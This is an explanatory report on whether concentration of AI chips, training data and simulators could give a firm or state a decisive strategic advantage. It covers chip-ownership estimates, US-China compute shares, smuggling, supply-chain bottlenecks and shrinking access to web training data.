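# Concentration of computing power, training data and simulators, and whether it gives a decisive advantage

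## What is concentrated, and what a decisive advantage would be

A small number of companies and governments hold most of the computer chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), much of the data that AI developers train on, and the best programs for simulating weather, weapons, machines and battles. Some writers argue that a company or government with these resources could permanently out-plan or defeat every rival. Critics answer that technological leads fade, that nuclear weapons still deter attack, and that simulators make errors that more computing power does not fix.

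The idea is older than today's AI systems, but it entered mainstream policy only recently. Mateusz, who analyzed it for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates its rise to 2024 and credits mainly the essays *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later recommended a state program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Judging the claim requires knowing what the holder has and how large a lead would have to be to be decisive.

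### Compute, data and simulators

*Compute* is the capacity of computer chips, here mostly chips built for AI, to do calculations. Developers use it mainly to train AI models and to run them. In training, a program processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The developer can then run many copies of the model at once, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A lead in compute may therefore give a developer a more capable model, more copies of an equally capable one, or some of each. How developers divide their compute changes from year to year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and about half to serving users.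 In 2024, research and training took the larger part, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Chips differ too much in speed to be compared by count alone, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its standard because it was once the most widely used AI chip. Analysts divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

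The H100-equivalent is a rating of computing speed and doesn't measure work done. AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks step by step, also need fast memory and fast links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated compute grew 2.6-fold. Two holders with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore get quite different amounts of work from them. Many physics simulators need 64-bit arithmetic, and a chip's 8-bit rating is a poor guide to how fast it does that.

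*Training data* is whatever an AI model learns from: web pages, books, images, computer code, and answers that developers pay people to write or grade. Unlike a chip, it is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues build much of their case for regulating compute on this contrast. A government can keep chips out of a country, because a chip is an object and very few factories make good ones. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, and a rival who uses a copy takes nothing away from the original. Some developers even publish *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hoard of data is thus an advantage only while it stays secret or the law keeps others from using it. (A thief who steals a trained model still needs chips, and with few chips can run few copies.)

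A *simulator* is a program that imitates how a real system behaves over time. A weather simulator starts from measured temperature, pressure and wind at points on a grid, uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate conditions at each point a few minutes later, and repeats that step until it has a forecast for next week. Engineers simulate car crashes in much the same way, and armed forces simulate battles using rules for movement, detection and fire. Simulators are useful because a planner can try a thousand versions of a plan and carry out only the best one.

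A simulator's usefulness depends on how well it imitates the real system. A *high-fidelity simulator* is one whose outputs closely match measurements of that system for the purpose in hand. The purpose matters because a simulator that forecasts tomorrow's wind well may be worthless for forecasting the wind two months ahead. More compute allows a finer grid and more trial runs, but it does not supply a rule that the programmers left out. There are also hardly any recent measurements of war between great powers to check a simulator against.

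### Measuring concentration

Concentration means that a few holders have a large part of the total. Economists commonly measure it with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI): square each holder's share in percent, then add the squares. Suppose four firms hold all the chips in some market, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

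On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with very many tiny sellers scores close to 0. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The index is a crude measure of power because it doesn't show whether the leader outweighs all its rivals combined, which is what an argument about domination depends on. A market in which one firm has 55 percent and hundreds of tiny firms share the rest also scores about 3,000. The leader in that market outweighs everyone else put together, but in the four-firm market the firms with 30 and 20 percent can outweigh the leader by pooling their chips.

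The result also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. If the firm with 40 percent rents half its chips to a fifth firm that owns none, the index by owner is still 3,000. The shares by user become 20, 30, 20, 10 and 20 percent, which lowers the index to 2,200.

### Owning, renting, hosting and legal power

Arrangements like that are normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from *hyperscalers*, the largest data center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though Meta has no cloud business), and from specialist cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to xAI, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented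 chips under the company that rents them out, so a developer that uses many chips can still rank low in its table.

The country where a chip is located and the country where its owner is based also have some power over it. For example, OpenAI might train an AI model on chips that Microsoft owns in a building in Norway. OpenAI decides what runs on them for as long as its contract lasts, and Microsoft can decline to renew the contract. Norway can inspect the building or cut off its power. The US government has legal power over Microsoft, an American company, wherever it operates. Lawyers call Norway's claim territorial and the American one a claim by nationality.

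National statistics understate how often a data center is hosted in one country but subject to the legal power of another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the investment value. The estimate is rough, because it uses investment as a proxy for compute and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. They also warn that legal power does not guarantee control, since Washington's ability to switch off a data center abroad would depend on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Still, a country that builds data centers at home to be independent may gain less independence than it expected. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape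 of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reaches a similar conclusion about the "sovereign" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft and others now sell to governments, which add local control but often change the form of a country's dependence rather than end it.

Governments can also use their legal power before anyone installs a chip. *Export controls* are rules that forbid the sale of goods to certain countries or require a license for it, and since October 2022 the United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips bound for China. Smugglers still get chips into China, and the central estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's compute by the end of 2025.

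In ordinary times, renting compute is enough to train a leading AI model. In a crisis between states, a renter could lose its lead overnight if someone else decided to cut off its access, and whoever could command the owner or seize the building would control the compute.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other assets that is large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A holder can be far stronger than anyone else and still fall well short of this.

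Mateusz points out that the United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get what it wanted from any of those wars. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact. A state willing to kill the islanders could take the island quickly, so the example is weaker than it looks, but it shows that the size of lead a holder needs depends on the losses and harm the holder will accept.

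The ability to cause a global catastrophe is also different from the ability to dominate the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) introduces a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a risk of a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more. The large nuclear powers reached that threshold long ago, but none of them dominates the others. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require safety from every existing and future attack. The requirements also change over time, since a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

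The standard example of a temporary monopoly is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, recalls that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war while Soviet forces still could not answer in kind. Nobody launched one, and the Soviet Union caught up with the help of its spies. We cannot tell from history whether the monopoly was decisive while it lasted. In a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one participant thought that early strikes on Soviet cities could have led to American world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

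The episode does raise the question of will. Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's definition requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Under that definition, a weapon that kills most of humanity might be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for weighing evidence about chips and simulators, because that evidence bears on ability and hardly at all on will.

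### The four links

Any claim that concentrated inputs give a decisive advantage needs a chain of four links:

1. One holder has a much larger share of compute, data or simulators than its rivals, and can keep using it.
2. The larger share gives better AI or better simulation.
3. Better AI or simulation gives better plans, better weapons or faster economic growth.
4. Those gains produce an outcome that rivals cannot reverse.

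If each of the four links in the chain had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 24 percent of the time. Sotala's work suggests that the odds are better where several routes lead to the same end, because only one has to work. If better plans, weapons and growth were independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66 percent. But the routes are probably not independent. For instance, nuclear deterrence, if it holds, may block all three.

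The firmest evidence available comes from counts of chips, audits of data and inventories of simulators, which measure holdings but not what anyone can do with them.

Test scores help show whether more inputs produce more capable AI models, and comparisons with real measurements do the same for simulators. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that for over a decade AI models trained with more compute have scored better, across several factors of ten in compute. This is good evidence that compute improves capability, but it concerns amounts of compute, not shares. When compute must be multiplied to raise scores noticeably, a rival with half as much may be only slightly behind. The compute needed to reach a given score also falls over time. In late 2024 the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4, OpenAI's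 2023 model, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that the leaders use the same savings to train still larger models, and so stay ahead. That is a good answer if the advantage comes from being in front, but not if a rival needs only some fixed level of ability to defend itself, because followers can then reach that level at low cost.

The evidence on whether capability turns into plans, weapons or growth comes from the mathematics of forecasting error, economic models, experiments with simulated wars and the record of real ones. Sotala observes that an AI system need not excel at everything, since superiority in a few crucial fields, such as cyberwarfare or biological weapons, might be enough for a decisive advantage. Pimpale collects the objections that a new weapon takes electricity, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence, and that armed forces must then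 fit it into what they already have.

Irreversibility is the hardest link to test because no state has ever held a decisive advantage over the modern world, so all the evidence is by analogy. The best evidence comes from how states and markets have behaved: how fast rivals copied earlier technologies, whether weaker powers could still retaliate, and whether an economic lead ever compounded until no one could contest it, which the research organization RAND calls a *decisive economic advantage*. The speed of AI progress also matters a great deal. Pimpale argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the first project to get there would be alone at that level, while progress over months or years would let several projects advance together without large gaps between them.

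## Counts of AI chips: which firms and states hold them

Nobody publishes a register of the world's AI chips. Nvidia does not itemize its customers' orders, the large cloud companies rarely say how many chips they have, and even less is known about China's data centers. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, analysts' estimates, customs records and satellite images. Epoch publishes its methods, so anyone can check which figures are well supported and which are closer to educated guesses.

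### How the estimates work

Estimates of who holds AI chips start with total sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists chipmakers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports as its sources. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives roughly the number sold.

Dividing those chips among owners is harder. Financial analysts thought Microsoft, for example, accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought nothing else from Nvidia, which makes its share of data center sales about 21 percent. Epoch therefore estimates that Microsoft bought about 21 percent of the chips Nvidia sold that year, excluding versions for the Chinese market, and makes a small correction because the largest buyers pay less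 per chip.

The researchers checked such guesses in two ways. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, so those customers' shares have to add up to about half. The researchers also compared the guesses with the capital spending that companies report. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of 11 percent through 2025, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. The researchers found that implausible and raised the share to about 13 percent. They then ran a Monte Carlo calculation, which repeats the estimate many times with random values from each input's plausible range, to get a range instead of a single number.

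Raising Meta's share was a sensible judgment call, and the estimates contain several others like it. The analysts' figures mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, but Nvidia shipped nearly three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so most of a company's compute at the end of 2025 came from the year with the least evidence about buyers. Even for Google's own chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That difference of 1.4 million is larger than the dataset's total for Chinese companies.

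Researchers can use customs records to count chips without knowing who bought them. Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border before anyone can use them. In October 2026 the group began adding up those shipments and each country's own production to estimate where chips end up.

Epoch AI also counts data centers one at a time. Its researchers use satellite images of a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips draw, and so roughly how many there are. By September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The rest is in buildings the researchers have not yet examined.

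### Firms as owners

At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were TPUs. The dataset leaves out some chipmakers, but the five companies would still own most of the compute after any plausible correction. The order of the companies below Google is much less certain.

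Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new compute arriving each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That equals half the TPU capacity Google had built up by the end of 2025.

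Google may not own all of the new TPUs. Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, but the ownership estimates have so far credited every TPU to Google. If those sales go ahead and the method stays the same, the estimates will overstate Google's share.

### Firms as users

The companies that train the leading AI models hold much less computing power than the hyperscalers, with their 71 percent share. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from that figure and the likely mix of chips that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar estimate. Anthropic probably had a million or more. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000.

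The shares these numbers represent depend on whether the world total counts chips sold or chips in operation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, only about 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had between 20 and 30 percent of the compute in operation at that time, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta perhaps had another 15 percent. These five, the best-supplied frontier developers, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

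The estimates for Google and Meta are the weakest. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own AI models. The rest supports its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and older products. So although Google has by far the most chips, it may not have given its researchers more than OpenAI had. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for users' feeds.

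Companies that own chips can change how they use them. In late 2025 Meta shifted its priorities sharply toward frontier AI, and it could do so with chips it already had, whereas a company like OpenAI has to find someone willing to rent it more. In a contest that lasts a few months, the chips a company owns but uses for other things are therefore a reserve, although diverting them reduces the owner's revenue.

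Developers that rent may still end up using most of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

After two and a half years the formula gives 41 percent, and after five years 84 percent, which the group rounds to about 80.

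The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's total grew 3.5-fold a year, the pair would have only 39 percent after five years. If it grew 2.5-fold, the recent pace for new additions, they would need every chip in the world in less than three and a half years, so their own growth would have to slow before then. Money also limits their growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the leaders had used up everyone else's compute, that spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth.

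The 84 percent would also be divided between two competitors. If they split it evenly, each would have 42 percent, less than all its rivals combined. Both would still depend on companies that rent out chips unless they had bought their own by then.

### States: 5, 10 or 15 percent for China

Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The similarity to the hyperscalers' 71 percent is a coincidence, since some of their chips are abroad and many chips in the United States belong to other companies. The American share has been rising, and a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but that many of them are slower types.

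Other published figures for China are 5 percent and 15 percent. All three come from the same research group, and they differ mainly in what they count.

| Measure | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chinese-made chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | just over 5% | no | Huawei's only | no |
| Location, since 2022 | about 10% | as far as trade records reveal them | yes | no |
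| Known clusters, May 2025 | 15% | if the cluster is known | if the cluster is known | no |

Smuggling could account for most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Just over 5 percent of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is a little more than a million. The group's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000, and the world total already includes those chips because Nvidia sold them. Counting them as China's raises its share to between 8 and 9 percent. The low estimate of 290,000 would give China about 7 percent, and the high estimate of 1.6 million about 13 percent. The ownership data cover no Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, and the others may supply some of the remainder.

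Domestic production explains less than one might expect, because Huawei's chips are in both figures.

The 15 percent figure for China comes from a list of known clusters, meaning large groups of linked AI chips. Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the clusters' total performance in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the list, which has more than 500 systems but covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of all capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound because so much of China's capacity is hidden. That is right for the amount of compute in China, but 15 percent is not a lower bound on China's *share*, because the list also misses most American capacity. The newer customs-based estimate is a better guide to the share.

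All three figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese developer can train an AI model in a Malaysian data center without any chips entering China. No public source gives a good total for these rentals, though there are signs that they matter. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian data centers seeking American customers in November 2026, as new US chip rules took hold and rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell. If those data centers lost Chinese customers, China's usable compute shrank that month without changing any of the three figures.

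### Smuggled chips and Huawei's chips

The high estimate for smuggling is more than five times the low one, as one would expect of a trade whose participants hide it. The evidence is fragmentary. Epoch AI cites a US indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. It also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

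Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments between the two countries. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the $3.2 billion gap proves nothing about any particular shipment, but a gap this large is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone.

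Counts from documents are probably too low. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records, counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A newer estimate is also higher than the median of 660,000, which covers chips through the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the ratio for OpenAI's data centers (1.7 million for 1.9 gigawatts). The conversion is rough because older chips do less work per watt, and the newer figure may cover most of 2026 as well. The two estimates are compatible, but together they suggest that the true number is more likely to be above 660,000 than below it.

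China's main legal alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its best, the Ascend 950, has about half the rated speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the optimistic end of the range.

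A shortage of memory limits Huawei's chip output most. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei has turned to a slower kind of memory for half of its 2026 output. Another 430,000 chips depend on Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and the researchers expect that stock to run out during the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

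These forecasts assume that Huawei and its suppliers make no unexpected breakthroughs and that Nvidia keeps to its ambitious schedule. But a gap of 25 to 1 leaves a lot of room for error in either direction.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It is expected to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Horinger now has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while OpenAI's data centers got about 900 in 2025. China can partly compensate by building more power plants, but it would need nearly twice the electricity for the same rated compute.

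The American lead over China in AI chips ranges from 5 to 1 to about 25 to 1, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's list of known clusters gives 5 to 1, with about three-quarters of the performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The location figures, 72 percent against 10, give about 7 to 1. Comparing the hyperscalers with all Chinese owners gives almost 14 to 1, and comparing Nvidia's production with Huawei's gives about 25 to 1. The lower ratios matter more for a confrontation next month, because each side would fight with the chips it can already reach. The ratio of 25 to 1 would matter in a long contest in which China could get no more foreign chips.

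### From rated compute to useful work

A ratio of 7 to 1 in rated compute may differ from the ratio of work done, because chips often sit idle waiting for data, and how often depends heavily on software. Nvidia's software has had many years to mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. On this evidence, the gap between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's is wider in practice than in rated compute.

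The gap may be narrower for some jobs. When an AI model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 if it sells for around $20,000. Huawei also links 384 chips into one tightly connected system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. However, the United States gets most of the newest chips, which Bogaart and colleagues note can run AI models better than their rated speed suggests.

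None of these figures measures how heavily a whole company or country uses its chips. A data center may be full of chips but lack the power or customers to keep them busy, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Satellite images of cooling equipment show how much power a site could draw, but not how much it draws on an average day.

It is even harder to tell from outside what the chips are used for. The chips that recommend videos on Instagram could help design a weapon without any visible change to the building. The nationality of a chip's owner also doesn't reveal whose AI model the chip runs. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese AI models a platform to spread. Every customer who runs a Chinese open-weight model in Virginia increases both the use of American compute and the reach of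 a Chinese developer. Counting chips can't show whether that strengthens the United States or China, because the answer depends on what one thinks the compute is for.

### The supply chain

Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their production. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for each layer of the industry, from the AI models people use down to the minerals in the chips. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score.

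| Layer | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Packaging's score is therefore 90 squared, or 8,100. The lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips all come from the Dutch company ASML. Only the top two rows of the table score below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

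Epoch AI's ownership estimates give a score similar to the one for cloud platforms. If Google has 25 percent, Meta has 11 or 12 percent, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split about 35 percent, the concentration index is between about 1,150 and 1,600, assuming that no other owner has more than 5 percent. By the usual standard of antitrust law, the market is not highly concentrated, even though these five hyperscalers hold 71 percent. It would be if they acted together, or if a government could direct all five.

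Akimitsu is careful about inferring market power from the index. Economists have long warned against doing so directly, since a firm may have a large share because it is better at the job. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. One study Akimitsu cites found that between 1990 and 2014 concentration rose in the United States as a whole but fell in local markets. Akimitsu argues that this problem is smaller for packaging or lithography, where buyers have few or no substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. That seems right for lithography. The argument is weaker for minerals, because the index there treats a whole country as one seller. China's gallium producers have monopoly power only when Beijing directs them, which it has shown it can do.

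Akimitsu also finds that, for every mineral with known reserves, the deposits are spread more widely than the refining. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, given time and money. Lithography machines would be far harder to copy.

A supplier that controls a bottleneck can't threaten much by raising its price. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a large increase would hardly change the price of the finished product. Cutting off the supply is the greater danger, and the fast growth of compute makes it more damaging. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all compute is less than a year old. A country that held 10 percent of the total and kept all its chips, but received no new ones for a year, would see its share fall to about 4 percent if everyone else continued as before.

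If a war or blockade closed Taiwan's packaging plants, almost nobody would get new chips, and the United States would keep roughly the 72 percent share it has. China would also suffer more in other ways, since a study listed in Epoch AI's overview estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

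## Audits of training data: what is public, licensed and private

Analysts can track chips through sales, shipments and electricity use. Training data is much harder to track, because a company can copy it without buying anything and a disk's appearance doesn't reveal what is stored on it. The main public audits cover websites and published datasets. None of them estimates Google's or China's share of the world's training data, as the chip estimates do for compute, and it isn't obvious what unit such an estimate would use. A Wikipedia article, a recording of an engineer fixing a bug and drone footage of a tank are all data, but there is no common unit for comparing them, as the H100-equivalent is for chips.

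Language models learn mostly from public web pages. Developers add archives they license from publishers, records of people working with AI systems, and tasks that experts write for models to practice on. Robot makers need recordings from cameras, motors and touch sensors, which they get mainly by running robots, and armed forces need pictures of war. Anyone can copy the public web pages, but most of the other data starts out with one holder, who chooses whether to sell it.

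### Websites closed to crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that fetch one page after another. A site's owner can ask a crawler to stay out by naming it in a file called robots.txt. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, studied how many owners do this, starting from three public collections of web text widely used for training. They took the 2,000 sites that supply the most text to each collection, just under 4,000 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 sites at random. They then looked up old copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service, month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

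In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text in the three collections came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sites it was 20 to 33 percent, up from less than 3 percent a year earlier. These figures count a site as restricted if it bars even one developer, so the share closed to any single developer was smaller. In one collection, 25.9 percent of the text from the largest sites came from sites that barred OpenAI, compared with 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta's, so the two hyperscalers kept more access than OpenAI.

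A newer audit counts websites rather than text, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. About 11 percent of the sites fully barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did a quarter of the top thousand. News outlets were stricter, especially those rated high for factual reporting, 55 percent of which barred the crawler, compared with 4 percent of those rated low.

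Companies that want publicity, by contrast, rarely block training crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that only 3.2 percent barred any training crawler. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, but their result fits the earlier audits, because owners mostly block crawlers from sites whose text they could otherwise sell.

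A site's robots.txt file can only ask crawlers to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it. But *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare caught the search company Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had barred its crawler. Barring a crawler also doesn't remove copies that already exist. FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of educational web pages, and more than a fifth of its text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now bar the crawler that gathered it. Anyone can still download that text.

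A latecomer therefore loses mainly new text, and the loss so far looks modest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. They found that the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025, while the share of educational text rose slightly.

### How much public text is left

Everyone who trains on public text will eventually run short of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when, counting text in *tokens*, fragments that average about 0.8 of an English word. They used Google's search index to estimate the number of web pages, and a large public crawl to estimate how much text a page holds:

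250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged only 10 to 40 percent of web text usable, because much of it is junk. But a developer can train on the same text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much. That left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

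The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers might run out of data between 2026 and 2032, a period that has already begun.

Running out of public text would make private text more valuable. The same researchers estimate that the whole internet, including pages that search engines don't index, holds 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times as much as the indexed web. Much of what people write online is on social networks and other platforms, whose owners can train on text that outside crawlers never reach.

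Video depends even more on one platform. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets. YouTube had supplied nearly a million hours each of speech and video, while the next largest source of either had supplied less than 100,000. Outsiders have copied a lot of YouTube, but Google, which owns it, has the whole archive and can make copying harder.

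Compute can make up for some of the shortage of text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows about 3 percent a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. The researchers used only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the AI model stopped working because the model began to memorize the text. When the researchers penalized memorization much more strongly and averaged several models together, they got results that would have required about five times as much text with the ordinary method.

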